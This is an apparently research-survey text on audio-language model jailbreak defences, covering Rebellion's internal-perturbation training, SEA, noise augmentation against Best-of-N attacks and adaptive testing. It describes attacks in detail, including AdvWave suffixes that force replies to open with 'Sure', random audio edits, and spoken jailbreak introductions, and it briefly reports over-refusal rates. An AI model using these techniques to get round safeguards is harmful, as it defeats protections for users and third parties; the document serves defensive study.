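Rebellion applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen2-Audio doesn't normally do this, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on two sets of synthesized spoken questions. The safety set has 1,000 questions with target responses that reason about safety before they answer or refuse. The ordinary set has 1,000 math problems and 1,000 general instructions, also with written-out reasoning. Standard reasoning training minimizes

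α · L_safety(θ) + (1 − α) · L_ordinary(θ),

where α, normally 0.5, is the weight given to the safety set.

A model trained this way gave no harmful answers to plain harmful requests, but AdvWave still jailbroke it. In these tests, AdvWave appends about three seconds of sound to the request, optimized to make the model begin its reply with an empty reasoning block followed by "Sure". The model then skips the step in which it would consider safety. Putting more weight on the same safety data, by raising α from 0.5 to 0.9, made the model more vulnerable to AdvWave.

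Huang and colleagues then compared the model's features for the same requests with and without the added sound. The features moved only slightly, but the share of requests where the model's next word was "Sure" rose from 0% to at least 74%. They conjecture that this representation drift causes the jailbreak. The comparison can't establish that, because any attack that changes the next word must change the features that produce it.

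Rebellion trains the model to keep its safety reasoning under the worst internal shift of a given size:

min over θ of max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of [ α · L_safety(θ, u) + (1 − α) · L_ordinary(θ) ].

Here u is the perturbation inside the model and ρ is the limit on its length. The ordinary loss has no perturbation. Instead of searching for u over many steps, Huang and colleagues approximate it in one:

u* = ρ · g / ‖g‖,

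where g is the gradient of the safety loss. Suppose g has only two entries, 0.3 and 0.4, so its length is 0.5. With ρ = 1, u* is (0.6, 0.8), and the loss rises by about 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is ρ‖g‖. Unlike a PGD step on the waveform, this step moves the entries in proportion to the gradient, because the limit applies to their combined length.

Each update of the weights requires three gradient computations:

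1. Compute the gradient of the safety loss without a perturbation, and use it only to find u*.
2. Compute the gradient of the safety loss with u* in place.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss without a perturbation.

The update then combines the gradients from steps 2 and 3 with weights α and 1 − α. Rebellion computes three gradients per update, one more than standard reasoning training, whereas a 50-step search on the waveform would add 50.

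### Does the perturbation change features or weights?

The paper is ambiguous about whether u is added to the representations or the weights, and it never defines the perturbed loss. Its text calls u representation drift or embedding noise, and defines a representation as the output of any layer of the model. But taken literally, the algorithm perturbs the weights, because the gradient that determines u* has the same symbol as the gradient that updates the weights. The paper also takes its one-step formula from sharpness-aware minimization, a method that perturbs weights.

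An earlier method with the same lead author supports the description in the text. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, trained text models to keep refusing harmful requests even after a customer fine-tunes them on partly harmful data. The objective has the same form as Rebellion's, but its equations explicitly add a perturbation to the output of every layer:

u_l = ρ · g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖,

where g_l is the gradient with respect to the output of layer l, and L is the number of layers. Because the denominator covers all the layers together, they share a single limit, and the layers that affect the loss most get the largest perturbations. Rebellion most likely applies this idea to an audio-language model, which would mean that it perturbs hidden features. That conclusion rests on the text and on the earlier method, not on Rebellion's own equations.

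The two possibilities overlap. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, changing the weights by U gives (W + U)h = Wh + Uh, so the layer's output shifts by Uh. Huang, Hu and Liu use the same reasoning to explain how fine-tuning causes drift. But the same weight change applies to every recording in a batch, while a feature perturbation can differ between recordings. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also treats them as separate tools, combining Vaccine's feature perturbation with a weight perturbation from another method because they act on different parts of the model. Whether it perturbs weights or features, Rebellion trains only on unaltered recordings and never computes an attack on the waveform.

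### Results on AdvWave and rephrased requests

The table shows attack success rates in percent, which Huang and colleagues call harmful scores. A classifier judged the answers. The AdvWave attacker had each model's weights and optimized new audio against that model.

| Attack | Original Qwen2-Audio | Standard reasoning training | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 12.31 | 0 | 0 |
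| Rephrased requests | 68.55 | 50.56 | 0 |
| AdvWave, 3 seconds | 90.00 | 26.25 | 1.25 |
| AdvWave, 6 seconds | not reported | 85.00 | 8.75 |
| AdvWave, 9 seconds | not reported | 90.00 | 28.75 |
| AdvWave, 12 seconds | not reported | 90.00 | 32.50 |

Every AdvWave rate is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests that the test used 80 requests and that 1.25% represents one harmful answer. A longer suffix gives the attacker more samples to optimize, and success against Rebellion was still rising slowly at 12 seconds, the longest suffix tested. At that length, Rebellion still did much better than standard training, which left the model at least as vulnerable as the original model was to a three-second suffix.

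The rephrased requests subtly reword the harmful question and contain no engineered sound. An encoder trained to match features would have preserved the new wording in its features, so it could not have lowered the requests' success rate from 50.56% to 0%.

Huang and colleagues checked ordinary performance with math and biology questions, and accuracy was the same as or slightly higher than with standard training. However, they did not measure over-refusal on harmless questions that sound dangerous, so some of the safety gain could come from the model refusing too readily. This is a real possibility for Qwen2-Audio, which refused 36.8% of such questions without any defense in the tests reported in *AEGIS*.

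### Refusing after "Sure"

With the 12-second suffix, 65% of Rebellion's answers began with "Sure", but only 32.5% of all answers were harmful. So at least half of the answers that began with "Sure" were not harmful.

Huang and colleagues show one such answer to a request for a virus that disables security software. The model left its reasoning block empty, as the attacker intended, and began its answer with "Sure, here is a virus". It then reasoned about whether its response complied with safety policies, concluded that someone could use the virus maliciously, and refused, a behavior Huang and colleagues call "thinking twice".

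They attribute the behavior to the training objective, which penalizes any failure to produce safety reasoning under the worst shift, including a shift caused partly by the model's own first words. This is plausible, because u* lowers the probability of safety reasoning throughout the target response, not just at its start. They don't report how often the standard model recovers in this way, so it's unclear how much of the behavior comes from Rebellion. The attack also optimizes only for the opening words. An attacker who optimized for a longer harmful reply would leave the model less opportunity to recover.

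### The effect of the noise level

Huang and colleagues varied only ρ. With ρ = 0, the method is the same as standard reasoning training. All figures are percentages.

| ρ | Plain requests: success | Rephrased requests: success | AdvWave, 3 seconds: success | Biology questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.56 | 26.25 | 43.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 13.39 | 1.25 | 40.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 46.13 |
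| 100 | 4.42 | 0.42 | 28.75 | 38.71 |

A perturbation with ρ = 1 was enough to stop nearly all the AdvWave attacks, but stopping the rephrased requests took a larger one. At ρ = 100, the model was slightly more vulnerable to AdvWave than with no perturbation, and it answered some plain harmful requests again. Huang and colleagues suggest that the perturbed safety loss becomes too hard to reduce at this level, so the model fails to learn the safety reasoning properly.

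A developer can set the limit on a waveform perturbation by its loudness, but no calculation converts a value such as ρ = 10 into a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) or a suffix length. The developer has to find a suitable ρ by trial, and a value that works for one model may not work for another. Some internal shifts of size ρ may also be impossible for any sound to produce, in which case part of the training defends against attacks that can't happen.

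Rebellion doesn't test random internal noise as a comparison, but Vaccine does, using text models fine-tuned on partly harmful data. Gradient-based perturbations with ρ = 10 left 44.2% of answers harmful, with 89.0% accuracy on the customer's task. Random noise strong enough to lower the harmful share to 37.2% cut accuracy to 56.4%. Random noise did not beat a gradient-based perturbation on both measures at any setting.

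### SEA: safety training without recordings

Rebellion still needs a spoken version of every training question. In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) replace the recordings with synthetic embeddings, which are feature vectors computed to make the model behave as if it had received a particular sound. They tested this with images, video and audio, using Qwen2-Audio for audio.

Suppose the bookshop wants its assistant to refuse spoken requests to reveal the murderer. Lu, Peng and colleagues would start with a written request and its refusal, then proceed as follows:

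1. A language model picks out the harmful phrase, "reveal the murderer", and replaces it in the written request with "this activity".
2. The encoder processes silence, and its output becomes the starting value of the embedding, E.
3. With all the model's weights frozen, gradient descent changes E until the model, asked what is in the audio, replies that it contains speech about revealing the murderer. A question about the speaker has to produce a randomly chosen answer too, such as a woman speaking English in an angry mood. This adds variety.
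4. The developer unfreezes the weights and trains the model to refuse when it receives E along with the written request to carry out "this activity".

The search in step 3 minimizes

−½ [ log P(y₁ | x₁, E) + log P(y₂ | x₂, E) ],

where x₁ and x₂ are the questions about content and speaker, and y₁ and y₂ are the desired answers. It took an average of 12 seconds per embedding on one consumer graphics card and succeeded 98% of the time. The embeddings also held up under different wording. When Lu, Peng and colleagues rephrased the question about content, 97% of the answers still included the intended phrase.

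They trained on 3,000 examples, a third of them harmless. They compared SEA with text-only training on the same examples, which used either supervised fine-tuning on good answers or preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows attack success rates in percent. In the last column, the recording contains only the harmful phrase, and the written request refers to it. That column averages the results with and without white noise before the phrase, because the paper lists the original model's two results in opposite orders in different places.

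| Training | Written request | Spoken request | Harmful phrase spoken, rest written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 7.7 | 29.2 |
| Text only, supervised | 5.1 | 4.8 | 18.9 |
| SEA, supervised | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Text only, preference | 6.6 | 4.9 | 27.2 |
| SEA, preference | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Text training carried over fairly well to requests spoken in full. SEA's advantage was largest where the text was harmless and only the sound revealed what the user wanted. The supervised version lowered scores on general audio tasks, while the preference version left them almost unchanged.

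SEA is not adversarial training, because it searches for an embedding that means a harmful phrase rather than one that makes the model comply. Its tests also include no optimized perturbations. A small change to the objective would make it adversarial. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an objective of this kind for models that take images. They search for feature vectors, placed before and after a harmful written question, that make an affirmative reply more likely and a refusal less likely relative to it. They then train the connector and backbone to refuse with those vectors in place, while keeping the image encoder frozen. The vectors represent an attacked image and an attacked piece of text, so the search does not have to run through the encoder.

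### Four places to train

A developer can train the encoder alone, the connector, the backbone on perturbed features, or the whole model on perturbed sound. The table compares typical versions of each.

| Where | What training perturbs | Attacks it can cover | Data it needs | Can it learn to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | Sound | Perturbations that shift the encoder's features | Plain audio | No, it can only preserve the backbone's existing refusals |
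| Connector | Sound, after a frozen encoder has processed it | The same, if the encoder's features still contain the words | Plain audio, or harmful requests with refusals | Only by sending features that the backbone already refuses |
| Backbone features | Internal features | Perturbed sound and reworded requests, if they cause similar shifts | Harmful requests with refusals, plus ordinary questions | Yes |
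| Whole model | Sound | Perturbations like those in training, and harmful content like that in the data | Spoken harmful requests with refusals, plus ordinary questions | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues, who built ROSETok, argue for defending the encoder. They regard the speech tokenizer as the system's safety bottleneck and believe that defending only the language model takes more time and money. The attack by Ziv and colleagues supports the first point, since it controlled a model's output without using the language model backbone.

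Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the second point, and the available ones don't clearly support it. ROSETok's first stage used 96,700 hours of speech and 200,000 training steps on eight data-center processors. SEA's 3,000 embeddings would take about ten hours on a single consumer card, followed by fine-tuning on four larger processors. The comparison is uneven because ROSETok is a complete tokenizer built from scratch, and fine-tuning an existing encoder would take less compute. An encoder can also serve many models, while each backbone needs its own refusal training. Feng and colleagues object that training-based defenses need expensive fine-tuning and a lot of data, but they direct this at both SEA and the method of Alexos and colleagues.

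The case for training the backbone is that an encoder can convey a request accurately but can't correct the backbone's bad decision about it. AEGIS provides evidence for this on Qwen2-Audio. The defense freezes the original model and adds small trainable adapters to the backbone's later layers. A classifier in a middle layer switches them on when an input looks harmful. When trained on two of three jailbreak collections and tested on the third, the defense cut the rate of unsafe answers from 12.6% to 0.8%, from 16.7% to 0.8%, and from 42.5% to 0%, depending on which collection was held out. It didn't change the encoder's output, so the backbone was already receiving enough information to refuse. The collections consist largely of reworded, multilingual and multi-speaker requests, and the tests did not include attacks designed to beat the adapters.

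In principle, a developer could also change the sound or the encoder so that the encoder's features trigger refusal in an unchanged backbone. ALMGuard, by Jin and colleagues, adds a fixed perturbation to the input to do this. In the AEGIS comparison, it slightly raised the unsafe rate on all three collections and increased over-refusal by 12 percentage points. This is weak evidence against the general idea, because the researchers who ran the comparison were promoting a rival method and the collections differ from the optimized attacks that ALMGuard targets.

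The evidence for training the connector comes from images. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, trained LLaVA's connector to give similar output for clean and perturbed images. They compared it with the robust encoder by Schlarmann and colleagues on an attack that writes the harmful request inside the image. The attack succeeded 36% of the time against the original model, 34% with the robust encoder and 4% with the trained connector. They conclude that training the connector helps more than training the encoder.

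That conclusion is too broad, because an image of written words contains no engineered perturbation for a robust encoder to resist. The retrained connector may have passed on less of the writing. The robust encoder alone lowered the average success rate over five attacks from 45.2% to 43.8%, while also training the language model to refuse attacked images and text lowered it to 5.4%. Three of the five attacks used only text, which an image encoder does not process.

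Choosing to train the backbone still leaves the choice of layers. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2-Audio with AdvWave-P, a version of AdvWave that adds its perturbation to the speech. They removed one frequency band of the perturbation at a time, then measured how far the features moved from their values under the full attack and whether the jailbreak failed. After controlling for each band's energy, larger movements were associated with more failures. A standard-sized movement multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.9 at the connector's output and 2.5 at layer 30 of the 32-layer backbone.

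Chen, Kim and colleagues warn against treating this association as causal, so it may not mean that later layers are the best place to train. When they copied features from attacked recordings into the model at one layer at a time, the jailbreak returned 83% of the time at the connector's output and never at layers 18 to 30. The test used only 12 requests, and it would miss an effect that builds up gradually, because by those layers later positions in the text have already drawn on the unattacked audio. AEGIS's comparison suggests that the choice of layers matters less than when the defense acts. Adapters in every layer raised over-refusal by 22.1 percentage points, and always-on late-layer adapters raised it by 21.9, with similar protection. Switching the late-layer adapters on only for suspicious inputs kept the increase to 5.3 points.

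## Noise augmentation against attacks that try many random edits

Noise augmentation is a natural defense against an attacker who plays many randomly edited versions of one question, because it trains the model on the same kinds of edits. It also takes little compute, since software can speed up a recording or add traffic noise without calculating gradients.

### Choosing the edits and the target

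Noise augmentation looks for

min over θ of E[ L( f_θ(t(x)), y ) ],

where x is a recording, t is a randomly chosen edit and y is the target. The average, E, covers both recordings and edits. Adversarial training has a maximum over perturbations where this formula has an average over edits.

The training target determines what the model learns. A recognizer trained to produce the transcript learns to recover the words despite the edit. An encoder trained to match the features of the clean recording learns to ignore the edit. *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) describes an early method of this second kind, which penalizes the distance between a recognizer's internal representations of clean and noisy speech. ROSETok and StableToken apply similar ideas to speech tokenizers. If the target is a refusal, the language backbone learns to refuse harmful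 requests in edited form.

The clearest measurements are for transcription rather than jailbreaks. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained three versions of each of four speech recognizers on 100 hours of audiobooks: one on unedited audio, one with speed changes of 5% in either direction, and one that also had background sounds at random volumes and echo on 10% of the recordings. They tested every version on noisy speech and on perturbations optimized to produce a transcript chosen by the attacker. The table shows the word error rate (WER) in noise and the success rate of those attacks, both in percent.

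| Recognizer | WER: no edits | WER: speed only | WER: all edits | Attacks: no edits | Attacks: all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| Transformer | 19.9 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 100 | 100 |

Training on speed changes alone did little to improve performance on speech in noise, so developers can't assume that training on one kind of edit will help with another. Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation also improves resistance to optimized attacks, but the improvement is clear in only one of the four recognizers, and 74% of attacks still succeeded against that one.

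### Rare failures and the average

Averaging the loss over random edits can hide rare failures. Suppose one edit in 200 makes a model answer a harmful request, and the target refusal has a loss of 3 on those edits and almost zero on the rest. The failures then add only 0.015 to the average loss, and a batch of 64 edited requests would include at least one of them about a quarter of the time. Adversarial training would search for such failures instead of relying on random sampling to produce them.

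However, the average loss is the right thing to reduce against an attacker who also draws edits at random, because the attacker's chance of success per try depends on how common failures are, not on how bad the worst one is. If a model gives the target refusal with probability r, the loss is −ln r, which is never less than 1 − r. The average loss is therefore at least as large as the attacker's chance of getting any other answer. An average loss of 0.0005 on one request would keep the chance of a harmful answer to at most 1 in 2,000 per try.

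This guarantee applies only to the request and the mix of edits used to compute the average, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds an edit missing from training or makes a different request.

### How Best-of-N works on audio

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) developed the main attack of this kind while testing audio-language models. They used recordings of people reading 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. For each try, the attack draws a random setting for each of six edits and applies them in a fixed order: speed, pitch, background speech, background noise, volume and music.

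The settings come from a normal distribution, so most draws are much milder than the nominal limits.

| Edit | Nominal range | Range of about two-thirds of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.35 to 2.8 times normal | 0.77 to 1.3 times |
| Pitch | 20 semitones down to 20 up | 5 down to 5 up |
| Volume | 0.001 to 1,000 times normal | 0.18 to 5.6 times |
| Background speech, noise and music, each | SNR of −10 to 30 decibels | 5 to 15 decibels |

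(The paper's description of the edits calls 30 decibels the loudest background. That reverses the usual definition of signal-to-noise ratio, which the paper follows elsewhere.)

The attack stops at the first harmful answer or after 7,200 tries. A language model flagged the harmful answers and people checked them. Success rates against four models from 2024 were 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, and 87% for DiVA, an open model built from Llama 3 and Whisper's encoder.

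Some of this success comes from repetition alone, because a model that picks its words at random can answer a request on one try and refuse it on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore submitted the unedited recordings 500 times for comparison. After 500 tries, the success rate with edits was 3 times the rate without them for GPT-4o and 4.75 times for Gemini Pro.

### Single edits and scattered failures

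Across the models and a wide range of settings, a single change of speed, pitch, volume, echo, background or voice raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the models' training may already cover standard audio edits well, but Google and OpenAI haven't published enough about that training to check this guess. If it's right, existing augmentation protects against one edit at a time, though it did not stop Best-of-N.

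The comparison between single edits and Best-of-N is also less direct than it looks, because the 5 points come from one try per request and the 59% to 87% from thousands. Combined edits rarely worked on a single try either. When Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random combinations to every request, no combination jailbroke either Gemini model on more than 4% of requests.

Successful recordings were also unreliable. Replaying them to Gemini Flash produced harmful answers 14.6% of the time on average, and only about 2% of the time for the median file. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same edits made success about ten times rarer. Even regenerating the files with identical settings, which gave recordings that sounded the same, lowered the average to 9.7%.

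The failures also didn't follow a pattern that a developer could easily target. Hughes and colleagues passed 1,804 edited recordings through Whisper's encoder. Half were successful jailbreaks, and their features overlapped completely with those of the unsuccessful half on a three-dimensional map. A classifier that received the six edit settings and the unedited recording's features predicted success only slightly better than chance. Gemini uses a different encoder, whose features might separate the two groups better. But on this evidence, training only on known successful edits would probably not protect against most of the others, so augmentation would have to make failures rarer across the whole range of edits.

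### The arithmetic of many tries

If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, a single try fails with probability 0.995. All 1,000 tries fail with probability 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the attack succeeds about 99% of the time. The table shows the chance of success for other values.

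| Chance per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |

If training cuts the chance that a single try succeeds from 0.5% to 0.05%, the attacker needs only ten times as many tries to get the same result, even though this would be a large improvement by the usual standards of safety training. Keeping the attacker's overall chance of success below 5% over 1,000 tries requires a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per try. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 60,000 tries on one request without any success.

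### Why differences between requests produce a power law

According to the formula, the share of requests that survive should shrink exponentially with the number of tries. Hughes and colleagues observed much slower growth in success, close to a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a · N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. They used it to forecast success on audio after 7,200 tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

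*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains the discrepancy. Each request follows the exponential formula, but some requests are much harder to break than others. For four requests with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per try, the average success rate is 19% after 10 tries, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. At each stage, the attacker has nearly finished breaking the easier requests and is starting to break the next one.

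The power law arises when the share of requests with a chance of success per try near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. After N tries, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mainly those with a chance below about 1/N, and their share is proportional to N^(−b). When this share is small, it nearly equals −ln(success rate), so −ln(success rate) also falls in proportion to N^(−b). If b is 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the number of requests that remain. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law for large N also requires this distribution of chances among the hardest requests.

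In the Best-of-N attack data used to check the explanation, Llama 3 8B was the exception. The attack's success against it rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the permitted number of tries, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the growth.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the growth is a true power law. In his experiments on text models, the exponent b drifts upward as N grows, so a forecast from a small number of tries can underestimate the attacker's success rate. Hughes and colleagues saw such underestimates for the models with the highest final success rates.

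Biroli also separates two reasons why a request might be easy to break. In his model, the chance of a harmful answer to request b under edit a is

p = e^(−α_b) · e^(−η_a/T),

where T is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. The baseline safety α_b is fixed for the request and sets a ceiling on the chance, while η_a is an obstacle drawn anew for each edit. For a typical request to Gemma-2-9B, the fitted ceiling is about 7%, and the average over edits is about 70% of that, or 5%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ceiling is about 16% and the average over edits is about 30% of it, which also comes to 5%. (Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each model to give broadly similar rates, so these figures don't rank the models.) A developer could therefore lower the ceiling by strengthening refusal in general, or leave fewer edits that come close to it. Only the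 average matters to an attacker who samples one answer per edit.

### The same edits help against one model and fail against another

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each edit separately on a much larger set of requests. They converted 4,700 harmful questions to synthetic speech, made 20 edited versions of each and gave most models one try per version. The table covers the 2,497 questions that were more explicit, or 262 of those for GPT-4o-Audio. The first row shows the attack success rate without edits, and the other rows show the change from that rate in percentage points.

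| Edit | SALMONN-7B | Qwen2-Audio | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 16.8% | 0.7% |
| First second five times louder | +21.3 | −4.3 | +0.4 |
| Half speed | +13.3 | −4.4 | +0.4 |
| Pitch 8 semitones higher | +8.8 | −3.2 | +1.2 |
| Pitch rising in steps of 4 semitones | −25.0 | −3.3 | +1.5 |
| Crowd noise | +16.1 | −7.7 | +0.8 |
| White noise | +7.0 | −4.6 | 0 |
| Screaming | +18.0 | −3.7 | −0.4 |

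Most edits made SALMONN much less safe and Qwen2-Audio slightly safer. For GPT-4o-Audio, one question is worth 0.4 points, so its largest change in the table is four questions. An attack's success rate can also fall because the model no longer understands the request, rather than because it refuses more often. That may explain why stepped pitch lowered SALMONN's rate so sharply.

Cheng and colleagues also mapped the internal features of SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and a third model, MiniCPM-o-2.6. In all three, the encoder's output grouped recordings mainly by edit, not by what the speaker asked. In Qwen2-Audio, the groups had largely merged by the last layers of the language backbone, while in SALMONN they stayed apart throughout. Both models use a Whisper encoder, so Qwen2-Audio's greater tolerance of single edits seems to come largely from its backbone. The maps show the features in only two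 dimensions, and they don't establish that the separate groups cause SALMONN's harmful answers.

Although Qwen2-Audio tolerated single edits, it was still vulnerable to repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues combined changes of voice, emphasis, speed and background into 32 versions of each of the 262 questions. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% for SALMONN and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio. They didn't submit the unedited recordings 32 times for comparison, so repetition alone may account for part of the rise.

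These results also show that Qwen2-Audio was far more likely to answer some questions than others. If every question had a 13.3% chance of being answered on each try, 32 independent tries would have drawn answers to 99% of them, but about half went unanswered.

In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for effective combinations of edits instead of drawing them at random. Their benchmark, AJailBench, starts from 1,495 written jailbreak prompts converted to speech and uses seven types of edit: changes of volume, pitch and speed, brief cuts, fades, inaudible tones, and natural sounds such as rain. Bayesian optimization uses the model's previous replies to choose the next combination and strength, to find replies that least resemble a refusal. They capped each edit at a strength where people still judged the request's meaning to be intact.

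The search raised the reported success rate for all five models tested, from 23.5% to 31.4% for GPT-4o and from 49.1% to 52.6% for Qwen2-Audio. But this measure counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The share of replies that a language model judged to violate OpenAI's usage policies fell for all five models, from 35.0% to 24.9% for GPT-4o. The replies also became less relevant to the prompts, though a separate harmfulness score rose slightly for four of the five models. Some of the additional successes are therefore probably confused or harmless replies, a likely result of searching only for replies that don't contain a refusal.

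### What augmentation training would have to achieve

If training cuts the chance that a try succeeds by the same factor for every request, the effect is nearly the same as dividing the attacker's number of tries by that factor. In the example with four requests, a tenfold cut lowers the success rate after 1,000 tries from 68% to 43%, and a hundredfold cut lowers it to 19%.

An attacker can also raise the chance that each try succeeds back up. Hughes and colleagues put a spoken introduction, written to get around refusal, before each request and then applied Best-of-N to the whole recording. On Gemini Pro, the attack then needed only 31 tries to achieve what had taken 6,000 without the introduction, a nearly 200-fold reduction. Because the introduction works through its words, it would probably work as well on a model trained with noise augmentation. If it did, it would cancel even a hundredfold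 cut in the chance of success.

Another limit of feature matching is that it can at best reduce Best-of-N to repeating the clean request, because an encoder that perfectly ignored every edit would give the backbone the same features each time. The 500-try comparison suggests that this would cut the success rate to roughly a third of its level for GPT-4o and roughly a fifth for Gemini Pro. Lowering it further requires training on refusals.

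No published study appears to have trained an audio-language model to refuse randomly edited harmful speech and then tested it against Best-of-N, so the benefit of such training is inferred from the arithmetic and from the results on transcription. Song, Jiang and colleagues propose training models to respond consistently to different edited versions of the same audio, but they did not try it. Some evidence suggests that stronger refusal helps even without changing the encoder. In the ten-model comparison by Feng and colleagues, a cautionary prompt cut the success rate of waveform Best-of-N from 22.3% to 2.2%.

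*AEGIS* comes closest among defenses that train a model to refuse audio jailbreaks. Across six models, its adapters lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included examples from the same benchmarks, and to 2.6% when it did not. One of those benchmarks, *JALMBench* (2025), contains 600 Best-of-N versions of each harmful request, but the experiments used other parts of it, and they used AJailBench without its optimized edits.

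A 0.4% success rate on single tries could correspond to a very high or very low success rate for Best-of-N. If every request had a 0.4% chance on each try, 1,000 tries would break 98% of them. If the model always answered 0.4% of the requests and never answered the others, more tries would not help the attacker. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to submit each request thousands of times. They would also need to compare a model that learned refusals from edited speech with one that learned the same refusals from clean speech.

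## Testing trained models against attackers who know the defense

Submitting the same requests thousands of times measures how well a model withstands one known attack, but attackers can also change the attack. If the bookshop retrains its assistant to ignore hiss, a customer with a copy of the new model can compute a new perturbation against it or disguise the attack as another sound. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. A test without adaptive attacks shows only that the defense stops the attacks its developers tried.

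### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Security engineers assume that an attacker knows how a system works when they judge its security, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to twelve published defenses for text models. Some targeted jailbreaks and others targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues tuned an attack to each defense, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defenses.

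Three of the twelve defenses train the model on examples of attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of injections, but 96% under a search that kept revising its injections. Another, Circuit Breakers, had an attack success rate of 100% on harmful requests from HarmBench. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), other researchers had also broken Circuit Breakers completely by making three changes to an attack from its original evaluation.

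Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on images that training on fixed or weak perturbations fails against new attacks. They find that optimizing new perturbations as the model changes does make it robust, but only to the kind of attack being optimized. By this standard, the method of Alexos and colleagues is promising because it recomputes every perturbation against the current weights. The second stage of ROSETok's training is less promising because it reused 2,000 recordings attacked in advance.

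The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best attack of each kind on defended versions of Qwen3-4B, a small text model. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. The adaptive attackers could see only the model's behavior, not its weights.

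*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends testing with both attacks left out of training and new attacks developed against the defended model. The first test shows whether the defense generalizes, and the second shows whether the weak point has only moved. AEGIS passed a test on a jailbreak collection left out of its training, but its developers did not test it against new attacks developed to break it.

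All these results come from text models, and audio may be harder to defend. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable, because an attacker has to swap whole words or pieces of words. An attacker can change audio samples by tiny amounts, so projected gradient descent (PGD) works on them directly.

### How a weak test flatters a defense

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor. For example, Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned recognizer had a much lower word error rate (WER) under a seven-step attack than under a 500-step one. Similarly, AdvWave jailbroke Rebellion far more often when the attack could add longer sounds.

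However, more steps don't always make an attack stronger. Nafez and colleagues tested TransferBreaker's version of Whisper-medium with a 50-step attack that adjusts its step size, and with 1,000 steps of plain PGD. The longer attack raised WER from 21.7% to 25.3% in Portuguese, but did slightly less damage than the shorter one in Polish. A tester should therefore run several attacks and keep the worst result for each recording.

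Some defenses hide the gradient that the attacker needs. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) studies this by putting a neural codec in front of a speech recognizer. The codec blocks the gradient by rounding speech features to codebook entries, much as a speech tokenizer does, and then rebuilds the sound.

Attackers commonly get around this by computing gradients as if the codec returned its input unchanged. With this method and a limit of 0.005 on each sample, Whisper's WER behind one codec was only 7.1%, but an attacker who ignored the codec reached 10.5% with a limit of 0.001. An attacker who knows about a defense can still ignore it, so a properly run adaptive attack should never do worse than a simple one.

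Prescott and colleagues found that the adaptive attack had barely changed the loss it was meant to optimize. They replaced it with one that treats rounding as a weighted average of nearby codes during the search, and tested the result on the real codec. Word error rate rose substantially at small and medium numbers of codebooks. The medium settings, which had looked best against the simple attack, mostly lost their advantage. StableToken and ROSETok also round their features, so tests of their finished tokens need attacks that account for rounding too.

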